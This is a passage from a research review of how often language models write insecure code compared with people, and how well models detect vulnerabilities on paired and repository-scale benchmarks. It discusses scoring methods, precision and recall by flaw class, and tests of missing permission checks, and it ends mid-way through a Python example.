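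| Python: unhandled unusual conditions (CWE-754) | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |
| Java: sensitive data in logs (CWE-532) | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| Java: hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 784 | 1,737 | 5,199 | 901 |
| Java: path traversal (CWE-22) | 14 | 2,886 | 3,738 | 4 |
| Java: SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1,208 | 1,874 | 2,731 | 903 |
| C: buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
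| C: race condition (CWE-362) | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |

In Python, all three models wrote command injection three to six times as often as people, and unsafe XML parsing at least 13 times as often. An unsafe XML parser follows references in an untrusted file and can expose files on the server. The models wrote SQL injection only 2% to 13% more often than people in Python. In Java, two models wrote SQL injection more often than people and one less often.

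Some tendencies are specific to certain models. Path traversal, in which a user-supplied file name leads outside the intended folder, occurred thousands of times in the Java code of two models but only four times in Qwen's. DeepSeek-Coder's code wrote sensitive data to logs eight times as often as human-written code did.

Missing permission checks are not among the ten leading classes in any of the three languages. But Semgrep matches patterns, so this is weak evidence of how often they occur.

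Human-written C contained more buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, and more high-severity findings overall (13,565 against 5,941 to 11,491 for the models). But the human functions were also longer, averaging 26 lines against the models' 7 to 15. Dividing the buffer overflows by the approximate number of lines gives about 3.9 per 1,000 lines for people and 4.1 to 8.5 for the models. The models' functions had fewer buffer overflows mainly because they were shorter, and Improta and colleagues think they were shorter partly because they omitted error handling and other functionality. Also, 16% of Qwen's C samples were empty or invalid, and Semgrep can't find flaws in code it can't parse.

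These models are old, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. Semgrep flagged 28% of its Python functions, against 15.5% of the human ones. The gap was smaller in Java (16% against 12.5%) and C (46.5% against 40%). Most of the findings in Claude's code involved injection or concurrency, a category that includes race conditions. Length is less likely to explain the difference here, because Claude's Python functions were about as long as the human ones. But the researchers had selected tasks on which at least two of the older models shared a type of flaw or defect, which probably puts any model with the same tendencies at a disadvantage against people.

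For C++, the result depends on the tool. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared 7,223 programs by three open-weight models with 1,695 human solutions to the same competitive-programming tasks. They ran the programs with two sanitizers, AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, the second of which reports faults such as integer overflow. The sanitizers found errors in 9.3% of the models' compiled programs and 2.6% of the human ones. Integer overflow was about eight times as common in the models' programs, and overflow of heap memory, which a program reserves while running, was ten times as common. Reads outside the bounds of an array or buffer were more common in human programs, at 1.2% against 0.8%.

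The human programs had an advantage because the contest had already accepted them. Three quarters of them passed every available test, compared with 19% of the models' programs. After adjusting for test results, Mahmud and colleagues still found that the odds of a sanitizer error were about twice as high for the models' programs as for the human ones.

A bounded model checker, which searches for inputs that cause an error within a limited number of loop iterations, gave the opposite result. It reported errors in 60% of the human-written programs it could decide and 57% of the model-written ones. However, it produced a result for only 40% of all programs, and many of the inputs it found broke the limits stated in the task. The sanitizer errors are better evidence of faults that can occur in use because they come from running the programs on the task's own tests, but they cover only the inputs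 in those tests.

The C study does not show the same excess of integer overflows. Semgrep reported about 1,100 in human code and between roughly 800 and 1,200 for each model. But Semgrep may have missed most of the overflows. Blain and Noiseux tried six other tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, on 90 samples for which they had a solver's witness. The tools flagged only two samples, both because of a different dangerous function in the same code.

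### Evidence from public projects

The matched studies use code that researchers asked models to write. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines what models contribute to real software. It covers changes to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025, and more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly recorded vulnerabilities.

Nobody had recorded which code came from a model, so the researchers used a classifier to guess. It combines five detectors built for ordinary text. The classifier labels a file as model-written if the most precise detector is at least 90% confident that a model wrote it, or if the weighted average of all five scores is at least 0.53.

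The classifier was right 72% of the time on a test set split equally between human and model code. Its results imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as model-written. In the GitHub projects, it labelled 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as model-written. With the same error rate, it would label about 29% of files as model-written even if people had written all of them. The human test files also dated from 2008 to 2010, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier recognises modern human code.

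This makes the study's breakdown by vulnerability class hard to rely on. Wang and colleagues attributed to models 43% of the vulnerabilities involving weak password hashing (CWE-916) and 51% of those that allow malicious formulas in exported spreadsheet files (CWE-1236). Access control accounted for only 9.6% in their grouping of the leading classes. They conclude that models' flaws come from unsafe patterns rather than from permissions or business logic. Tenzai's test, where the code's authorship was certain, suggests otherwise.

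Wang and colleagues also report that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, which would suggest that the templates came from a shared model. The paper makes this claim in its abstract but gives no count or example of them.

Controlled tests provide better evidence that different models make the same mistakes. All seven of Blain and Noiseux's models wrote the unguarded memory allocation, and all five of Tenzai's agents wrote the request forgery flaw. In Cotroneo and colleagues' Python data, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder had similar numbers of findings in most of the leading classes. But the models in each test received the same prompts, so these results don't show that copies of a flaw have spread between real projects.

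### The profile by class

In the table below, "often" means models wrote the flaw in most of the relevant tests, or wrote it several times as often as people did. "Rarely" means the flaw was uncommon even in tasks likely to elicit it. "Disputed" means studies disagree because they differ in oracle, setting or the age of the models.

| Class | Written | Evidence | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
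| Log injection | Often | Veracode: 88% of tasks | 2026, probably with older ones |
| Integer overflow | Often | Blain and Noiseux: 87% of integer tasks; Mahmud and colleagues: about eight times the human rate | 2024–2025 |
| System command injection in Python | Often | Cotroneo and colleagues: three to six times the human count | 2023–2024 |
| Server-side request forgery | Often, in one test | SecurityWeek: all five agents | Agents of late 2025 |
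| Missing authorisation and business rules | Often | SecurityWeek: a common API flaw; four of five agents allowed negative orders | Agents of late 2025 |
| Missing login limits and security headers | Often | Ong and Vikati: missing from all 12 applications | 2026 |
| SQL injection | Rarely, except in Java | Veracode: 17% of tasks; SecurityWeek: none exploitable | 2025–2026, probably with older ones |
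| Insecure cryptographic algorithms | Rarely | Veracode: 13% of tasks | 2026, probably with older ones |
| Cross-site scripting | Disputed | Veracode: 85% of tasks; SecurityWeek: none exploitable | 2025–2026, probably with older ones |
| Buffer overflow in C and C++ | Disputed | Improta and colleagues: fewer than people per function; Mahmud and colleagues: ten times the human rate on the heap | 2023–2025 |
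| Weak password storage | Disputed | Blain and Noiseux: 44% of authentication tasks; Ong and Vikati: none in 12 applications | 2024–2025; 2026 |

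## How well do models detect vulnerabilities?

On the hardest benchmarks of 2026, models can barely tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. In one study of 68 models, the best judged both versions correctly for 27% of the pairs. Models from the same year also find and exploit unknown flaws in real software, but that is a different task, and code review is more like the benchmark task.

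### How researchers build a detection benchmark

A detection benchmark needs code, a label for each piece and a rule for scoring answers. Most researchers take the labels from security fixes. When developers repair a publicly recorded vulnerability, the commit (the saved change) shows which functions they edited. Researchers label the version of each edited function before the commit as vulnerable and the version after it as safe.

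This produces thousands of real examples with little effort, but the labels are noisy. A security fix may also tidy up unrelated code, so a harmless function gets labeled "vulnerable". *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites an audit that found 20% to 71% of the labels in such datasets inaccurate. It also cites a manual inspection that found many functions were vulnerable only because of how other code called them. For example, a reviewer who sees only the function containing the memory allocation in "Broken by Default" can't know whether the rest of the program limits *n*.

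Benchmarks also differ in how much code they give the model. Many supply a single function for the model to judge. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* that someone has then already found the suspicious code. Other benchmarks supply a whole file, or a whole repository that the model has to search.

### Scoring by pairs

PrimeVul, a benchmark of C and C++ functions that Ding and colleagues published in 2025, introduced a stricter way to score verdicts on single functions. It pairs each vulnerable function with the version after the fix. The two are often nearly identical, so a reviewer can't get both right by recognising the project or the general kind of code. The reviewer judges each function separately, and each pair then has one of four outcomes:

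- both correct: the reviewer flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one
- both flagged
- both cleared
- reversed: the reviewer clears the vulnerable version and flags the repaired one

The table shows how three imaginary reviewers would score on 100 pairs. F1, a common summary of precision and recall, equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Reviewer | Both correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
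|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Flips a coin | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Skilled but cautious | 38 | 2 | 57 | 3 | 40% | 89% | 0.55 |

The reviewer that flags everything has perfect recall and the highest F1, but it gets no pairs correct. Of the three, only the cautious reviewer has any skill, yet its F1 is well below 0.67.

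A reviewer can also get pairs right by luck, as the coin does. Suppose a reviewer flags every function with the same probability *p*. It gets both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses them with the same probability. Subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones therefore removes the effect of luck, and Cichoń and Dmitruk call the result the net score. It is 0 for the coin and for the reviewer that flags everything, and 35 points for the cautious reviewer.

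The net score also equals recall minus the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of pairs that are correct or have both versions flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share that are reversed or have both versions flagged, so the both-flagged pairs cancel. For the cautious reviewer, 40% − 5% gives the same 35 points.

### Scores that follow the flag rate

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested how much this problem affects real models. They ran seven models through their developers' APIs, using the same prompt on six paired benchmarks, including PrimeVul and a set of 5,705 pairs they pooled from several sources. They ran another 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on 1,000 of the pooled pairs. Each model judged every function three times, and they used the majority verdict.

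The table gives results for five of the models on those 1,000 pairs. The recall and false-positive rates follow from the published pair outcomes.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Both correct | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
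| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 55.5% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 3.4% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have the same F1, but Grok judged more than twice as many pairs correctly. GPT-5.2 reached its score by flagging both versions as vulnerable in 82% of pairs. Across the 42 combinations of seven models and six benchmarks, F1 had a correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but only +0.16 with the share it judged correctly. The second correlation is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

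Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that a score for single functions reflects how readily a model flags code more than its skill. This is well supported for F1, but it doesn't hold for accuracy on a balanced set of pairs. That accuracy equals 50% plus half the net score, so a model can't raise it just by flagging more. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 55% and Grok 4.3's was about 61%.

For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their answers were not necessarily random, though, since 64 of the 68 models gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than chance would produce. The verdict therefore seems to depend mainly on the text that the versions share. For instance, a model may label a function that parses network data as vulnerable whether or not it contains the check that makes it safe.

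*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) found more extreme cases of the same behaviour on 417 pairs from the Linux kernel. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96% of the vulnerable samples from before 2025 but cleared only 4.5% of the repaired ones. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% of the vulnerable samples and cleared 94% of the repaired ones. Both models were right about half the time, but DeepSeek-R1 would warn a developer about nearly everything and GPT-4.1-mini about almost nothing. Telling the models which vulnerability class to look for hardly changed this. DeepSeek-R1 then flagged 99% of the vulnerable samples and cleared fewer than 1% of the repaired ones.

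Paired scores may understate what models can do. A repaired function may still contain a different flaw, so flagging both versions can be correct. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) also report in *VulnLLM-R* that some patches in these datasets don't fully fix the problem. Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single prompt and did not measure how well people do on the same pairs, so nobody knows how many pairs an expert could decide from the function alone. None of this explains why GPT-5.2 flagged 84% of repaired functions, unless most of them are still vulnerable.

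### Specialised detectors

Several research groups have tried to improve on simply asking a model whether code is vulnerable. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) compared three such systems on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs in October 2026. VulTriage adds CWE descriptions and facts about the program's data flow to the prompt. VulAgent has several agents propose possible flaws and check them against the project's code.

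In Lbath and Amini's Reva, a language model reads a function together with information about the project, such as where attackers' input enters and Semgrep's findings. Instead of asking the model for an answer, Reva uses a small classifier called a probe to convert the model's internal activity into a risk score. Lbath and Amini trained the probe on PrimeVul's labelled training functions and left the language model unchanged.

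| System | Language model | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Both correct | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reva | GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.0% | 40.0% | 22.3% | 2.3% |
| VulTriage | GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.2% | 46.0% | 26.0% | 7.6% |
| VulAgent | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.8% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| Reva | Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 40.5% | 22.1% | 3.0% |
| VulTriage | Qwen3.8-27B | 53.9% | 75.4% | 16.1% | 8.3% |
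| VulAgent | Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 32.2% | 20.2% | 11.3% |

Reva's main advantage is speed. It takes about a second per function, against six minutes for VulTriage on GLM-5.3-Flash, and the difference in their accuracy is within the margin of error. Reva's accuracy of 60% is low for practical use. If 20 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable and the same rates applied, it would find 12 and raise 392 false alarms, for a precision of 3%. Ordinary functions may be easier to recognize as safe than freshly repaired ones, which would make the real precision higher.

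When Lbath and Amini gave the same models the same prompt and asked for a yes-or-no verdict, accuracy was 7 to 9 points below the probe's. They take this as a sign that models hold information about vulnerabilities that their answers don't reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk found something similar, also using probes. On pairs of nearly equal length, a typical probe gave the vulnerable version the higher risk score 78% of the time, while verdicts from the six models they compared ranked the versions correctly only 50% to 57% of the time.

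But those probes fell to 55%, close to chance, on pairs where the fix removed code instead of adding it. They may mostly have learned to recognise the extra check that a typical fix adds. Lbath and Amini do not break down Reva's results in this way, so it is unclear whether their probe has the same limitation. A probe with this limitation would be less useful on new code, where the reviewer has to work out which check is missing.

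Two published results are much higher. VulTriage, using GPT-4o, reportedly got 33.8% of pairs correct, though Lbath and Amini could not reproduce this. Cichoń and Dmitruk mention a system that reached 64% on the same 435 pairs. Its agents write a "behavioural contract", a statement of what the code is supposed to do, before they judge the code. This could help them notice missing checks like the one in the invoice function. The 64% is a single result, however, and no model given only a function comes near it.

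Training a model specifically for detection has had mixed results. In December 2025, Nie and colleagues built VulnLLM-R by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the written reasoning of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, keeping only reasoning that ended in the right answer. On their test set, which covers Python, C, C++ and Java, VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 than OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two models it was trained on.

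In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, the same model judged only 7.3% of pairs correctly. The score was low partly because 27% of its answers lacked the verdict line that the researchers' program looked for. When other language models read the answers instead, the score rose to 12%. The two studies also used different kinds of samples. Nie and colleagues removed samples with doubtful labels and included ordinary safe functions alongside repaired ones, and a reviewer can judge ordinary functions without noticing a small fix. Their results show that the model is good at the task they trained it for, but they don't show that it can tell whether someone has fixed a particular flaw.

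### Files and repositories

A model searching a whole repository also has to decide where to look. Priyanshu and colleagues built 500 tasks from published security advisories, covering 290 repositories and 147 CWE types. An agent receives the general description of one CWE type and can run up to 15 read-only commands to explore the code. It then lists the files it identifies as vulnerable, and the researchers compare this list with the files changed by the real fix. In a second round, the agent gets the repaired repository and should report nothing.

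GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best of the 27 models in the first round. It averaged 31% precision and 22% recall, and its F1, calculated for each task and then averaged, was 0.229. Semgrep scored 0.086, higher than many of the language models. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a single correct file.

The problem with flag rates appears here too. GPT-5.5 correctly reported nothing in only 27.9% of the repaired repositories. GPT-5 Nano did so in 86.8%, but its F1 in the first round was 0.024. The small model Granite-4.0-1B reported nothing in all of the repaired repositories, but it never found a flaw. Antares-3B, a model specialised for this kind of search, nearly matched GPT-5.5 in the first round but correctly reported nothing in only 3.4% of the repaired repositories.

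These figures probably understate the models' ability somewhat. Fifteen commands is a tight limit for a large project, and a repaired repository may contain another, unrecorded flaw of the same type. But the task is easier than an ordinary review in one respect, because the agent is told which class of flaw to look for.

Models reviewing code may also stop too soon when it contains several flaws. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, December 2025) used a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to insert one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities into real source files of about 7,500 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments). Five models then had to list every vulnerability class in each file, choosing from MITRE's top 25.

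| Recall on C files | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.4% | 62.2% | 54.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.0% | 54.8% | 44.1% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 52.7% | 39.7% | 29.6% |

Llama-3.3-70B's recall fell by similar amounts in C, C++ and JavaScript as the number of flaws in a file increased. In C files with nine flaws, it found about four on average. In Python, however, its recall rose from 51.1% with one flaw to 59.4% with nine. Pushkar and colleagues attribute the declines to a tendency to report too few items.

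Another possible cause is that the labels record the flaws Qwen2.5-32B was supposed to insert. Adding nine working flaws to a file is harder than adding one, and if some insertions failed, the reviewers would be marked as missing flaws that didn't exist. The precision figures are also suspiciously high, close to 100% in nearly every condition, whereas models in the other studies often flagged safe code. The decline is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and all five models are now old.

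### Finding one flaw and finding all of them

These scores are hard to reconcile with what frontier models can do as attackers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, says that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, even though the network had no deliberately planted way in. The security company Irregular tests whether models can discover unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones, 39% on hard ones and zero on "elite" ones. Even the much smaller VulnLLM-R, working as an agent, found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five actively maintained projects.

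This is partly because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program contains 20 vulnerabilities and an agent has a 5% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Its expected recall is still 5%, so a developer who relied on it to review the program would miss 19 of the 20 flaws on average.

An attacker can also choose where to search, skip code that is hard to understand and return to a promising lead many times, while the reviewer of a pull request has to judge the submitted code.

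False alarms are a much smaller problem for an agent that can run the program than for a developer who has to investigate each warning by hand. The agent can try an attack on each suspected flaw and discard the ones that fail. It could flag half of all functions and still end up with a short list of working attacks, though testing them would take computing time. Most of the benchmarks above score the model's judgement without letting it run anything. When Nie and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, it flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, which is more than any developer would investigate by hand.

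The age of the models also matters. The newest OpenAI model in these detection studies is GPT-5.5, and Irregular measured a jump from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges. GPT-6 Astra might also do much better on PrimeVul's pairs, but attack results can't show this because they don't count the flaws the model missed before finding the one it used.

### Do the scores carry over to model-written code?

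People wrote nearly all the code in these benchmarks. A detector's score is a good guide to how well it will do on model-written code only if its skill carries over to different kinds of code.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (October 2026), Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens measured how CodeBERT, a small code model, performs when code changes in other ways. They trained it on pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. They held back all pairs from certain projects, some pairs from vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, and some pairs whose fix followed a pattern absent from the training data.

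| Test code | Both versions correct |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 39.5% |
| New fix patterns | 22.5% |
| Later period | 19.8% |
| New projects | 18.9% |

The model showed almost no skill on new projects. Its accuracy there was 51.7%, which implies a net score of about 3 points, so it must have reversed roughly 15% of the pairs. Ievtushenko and colleagues infer that the model systematically misjudges fixes in unfamiliar code, because its share of correct pairs was below the 25% that guessing would give, but the accuracy figures don't support this. On the later period its accuracy was 57.4%, which implies about 5% reversed pairs, so it kept some skill there even though its share of correct pairs was almost as low as on new projects.

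A model may remain confident even when it is less accurate on code unlike its training data. Ievtushenko and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and sorted the test code by its distance from the training data. Accuracy fell from 68% on the closest tenth to 54% on the farthest, but average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

Newer code may affect large models differently when they are only prompted, not trained on such pairs. Zibaeirad and Vieira found no general drop in accuracy between older kernel vulnerabilities and ones from 2025, but most of their models were already close to chance on the older code, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Reva, whose probe does need training, scored 66.2% on GLM-5.3-Flash in cross-validation and 60.0% on the test set. Lbath and Amini attribute the drop to the test code being newer.

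Model-written code isn't obviously harder to review. Improta and colleagues found that models wrote shorter C functions than people, and short functions may be easier to judge. The larger concern is that the benchmarks contain different flaws from those found in model-written code. All the paired tests above use C and C++, and many of their vulnerabilities are memory errors, while the agents in Tenzai's test built web applications with missing authorisation checks and server-side request forgery. A PrimeVul score is weak evidence of how well a model detects those classes of flaw, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

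None of these benchmarks directly compares human-written and model-written code. The benchmark by Pushkar and colleagues comes closest, using flaws that a model inserted into human-written code. That model, Qwen2.5-32B, also had the lowest recall of the five reviewers in all four languages, though it may just be a weak reviewer. A direct comparison would test the same reviewers on the same classes of flaw in human-written and model-written code, in the same language and in functions of similar length. It would also need a repaired version of every function. Without repaired versions, a reviewer that flagged model-written code more often, even when the code had no flaw, would seem better at finding flaws in it.

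## Which vulnerability classes do model reviewers miss?

When models review a whole repository, they overlook most missing permission checks. In two tests from 2026, general-purpose tools found only 10% to 14% of the known ones. On single functions, however, models flag permission flaws about 91% of the time. Recall for a vulnerability class therefore means little unless readers also know how much code the reviewer had to search and how often it flags safe code.

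### Precision in whole applications

Semgrep, which makes the analyser of the same name, published the most detailed test by vulnerability class, *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). The company ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 open-source Python web applications with a total of more than 800,000 lines of code. Each prompt named one class, told the agent that someone had reported several vulnerabilities of that class, and asked it to find them all. Semgrep's researchers then checked all 445 of the agents' reports by hand.

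| Class | Claude Code: correct reports | Codex: correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |

These percentages measure precision, although Semgrep calls them "true positive rates", a term that usually means recall. The company acknowledges that it could not measure how many flaws the agents missed. Precision may be low only because there was little to find. An application that uses parameterised queries throughout has no SQL injection flaws, so every report of one is false, and the prompt told the agent to expect several. Only 2 of Claude Code's 38 SQL injection reports were correct, but it could have found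 every such flaw in the 11 applications or missed dozens.

The table is also misleading about Claude Code's skill with IDORs, because 10 of its 13 correct reports came from one application, where all 10 of its reports were correct. In the other applications, only 3 of its 49 reports (6%) were correct, about the same rate as for SQL injection.

Comparing the two agents gives a minimum number of misses, if each correct report describes a separate flaw. Codex found none of the 13 IDORs that Claude Code found, so its recall for that class was zero. Codex also missed at least 12 cross-site scripting flaws. Claude Code found 5 path traversal flaws and Codex found 8, so Claude Code missed at least 3 and its recall was at most 63%.

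Naming the class in the prompt may matter a lot. Semgrep also tried Claude Code's `/security-review` command, which looks for many classes at once, on three of the applications. It found a single cross-site scripting flaw and none of the ten IDORs, although the application containing them was one of the three. Anthropic designed the command for pull requests, so running it on whole applications was not a fair test. Results also vary by chance, as Claude Code reported 3, 6 and 11 flaws when Semgrep ran its IDOR prompt three times on the application with the ten IDORs.

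### Recall for missing permission checks

A newer test by Semgrep (2026) does measure recall, but only for IDORs. Semgrep compared its own product, Semgrep Multimodal, with Anthropic's Claude Security running the Mythos model and with OpenAI's Codex Security. Multimodal uses fixed rules to trace data through the program and a language model to judge whether the permission checks along the way are adequate. The benchmark has 275 human-reviewed labels from four repositories, each marking either an IDOR or safe code.

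| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Multimodal | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| Claude Security with Mythos | 13.9% | 80.1% |
| Codex Security | 11.3% | About 40%, implied by its F1 |

Semgrep sells the product that won and leaves out details that could change the result. It does not name the repositories, say how many of the labels are real vulnerabilities or, more importantly, explain how it chose the 275 locations. If reviewers mainly labelled what the tools had reported, the benchmark lacks the flaws that every tool missed, and all three recall figures would be too high. The benchmark would also favour whichever tool reported the most.

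Semgrep does not disclose its prompts either. If it asked Claude Security for a general scan and Multimodal for IDORs, that alone could explain much of the gap, as the `/security-review` result suggests. The repositories also contain many flaws each (Multimodal found 63 that Mythos missed), and Pushkar and colleagues found that models tend to stop early in such code. Mythos's high precision would fit a tool that reports only its highest-confidence findings. The 13.9% therefore better reflects what Claude Security reported in this test than what Mythos can recognise.

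An academic test with better-documented labels produced a similar figure. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. Half are IDORs and a third are operations with no permission check. A plain agent running the open-weight model MiniMax-2.5, asked to audit each repository in full, found 3 of the 30, and the analysers CodeQL and Semgrep found none.

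Duarte and colleagues also have their own tool to promote, which found 19 flaws using the same model. But their labels come from public advisories and the developers' fixes, so the choice of flaws did not depend on what any tested tool reported. A language model checked whether each report described the right flaw, and its decisions matched a security researcher's in 81 of 85 cases.

Some flaws of this general kind are harder for models than faulty permission checks. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 132 business-logic flaws, which break a rule specific to the application. They removed product names and other clues so that agents could not simply recall a published vulnerability. Each agent had 20 minutes and $5 to exploit the flaw in a running copy of the application. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 27% of attempts with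 access to the source code and 20% without it.

Across the six agents, the success rate was 9 percentage points higher for authorisation flaws than for other flaws, and 12 points lower for flaws in workflows and callbacks. No agent found any of the flaws that required interpreting meaning in context.

These rates probably understate how often the agents would notice a flaw in review, because an agent that notices a flaw but doesn't exploit it counts as a failure. In one attempt, Kimi K2.6 read the source code of n8n, a workflow tool, and noticed that the function for stopping a job never checks whether the caller has access to it, but the agent never tried to stop another user's job. A reviewer that made the same observation on a pull request would have caught the vulnerability.

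### Recall on smaller pieces of code

Results on single functions look very different. In their survey, Wu and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on functions in C, C++ and Java. The table shows average recall for the classes with enough samples.

| Class | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 91% | 89% | 88% |
| Numeric errors, such as integer overflow | 89% | 87% | – |
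| Data validation | 87% | 86% | – |
| Memory buffer errors | 86% | 85% | – |
| Pointer errors | 79% | 86% | – |
| Authorisation errors | – | – | 91% |
| Data neutralisation, which includes injection | – | – | 88% |

Pointer errors were the hardest class to detect in C. The differences between classes were statistically significant in C but not in C++ or Java. But some classes had only about 30 vulnerable functions, so the study could have missed modest differences.

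Average F1 was between 0.65 and 0.68, about what a reviewer would score by flagging everything, so despite their high recall the models must have flagged a large share of the safe functions too. Wu and colleagues do not report false-positive rates by class, so the lower recall for pointer errors may only mean that those functions look less suspicious. The same doubt applies to the 91% recall for authorisation errors, particularly since a single function often doesn't show who should be allowed to call it.

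The evidence that models detect injection flaws in small programs is stronger. The OWASP Benchmark is a synthetic test suite in which each case is designed to be either vulnerable or safe. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on the Java version, which covers 11 types of vulnerability. GPT-5 had a recall of 98% and a precision of 78%. The paper gives no results by type, but GPT-5 missed only 2% of flaws overall, so it can't have missed many of any common type.

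Duarte and colleagues tested their tool only on the injection categories of the same suite. With MiniMax-2.5, it found 85% of the flaws in Python but also flagged 42% of the safe cases. In Java, it found all the flaws but flagged 62% of the safe cases. With Claude Sonnet 5 on the Python cases, recall rose to 95% and the false-positive rate fell to 14%, so the stronger model was better at distinguishing flawed code from safe code.

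Semgrep points out that a model may have seen this benchmark during training. Johnson and colleagues partly tested for this by renaming variables, methods and classes, and GPT-5's recall barely changed, at 96%. However, renaming does not hide the structure of the code, and results on small test cases are weak evidence of how well a model detects injection in a large application.

Some apparent misses are disagreements about labels. Nie and colleagues report results for VulnLLM-R by language and dataset but not by class. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes another specialised detector, tested newer models on Nie and colleagues' benchmark and lists the kinds of samples that all of those models got wrong. In some, the models confused missing authorisation with incorrect authorisation, or server-side request forgery with open redirects, where a site sends visitors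 to an address an attacker chose. A developer given the wrong label from one of these pairs might still look in the right place.

As with permission flaws, memory errors seem harder to find in a whole project. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.4 found 40% of the use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already freed. It found 63% of the null-pointer flaws, in which a program follows a pointer that points to nothing. The samples were small, about 25 and 35 flaws respectively.

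### Why reviewers miss permission checks

The best-tested explanation is that reviewers never read the relevant code. To find a missing check, a reviewer has to read the function that handles a request and confirm that no other code performs the check first. Duarte and colleagues used applications with a median of 220 routes, the addresses to which an application responds. Their plain agent could take up to 200 steps in each repository but took 59 on average, and in 24 of 30 runs it stopped because it considered the audit finished.

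Duarte and colleagues then had the same model examine every route separately, and it found 18 of the 30 flaws instead of 3, so an inability to understand missing checks can't explain most of the original misses. But it also produced an average of 119 reports per application instead of 6, and the share that a second model confirmed fell from 74% to 41%. "LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale" describes a similar problem with memory errors, where agents identified the relevant functions but did not examine all the places that call them.

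A model can miss a flaw in code it has read. The complete version of the tool found 19 flaws and missed 11. In 3 of the missed cases it never found the route, but in the other 8 the model read the route and did not report the flaw.

One possible reason is that a check exists but protects the wrong thing. Semgrep describes this as a common pattern among the IDORs that Mythos missed. In the invoice example, it might look like this:

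```python
def delete_line(request):
    invoice = load_invoice(request.params["invoice"])
    require_owner(invoice, request.user)
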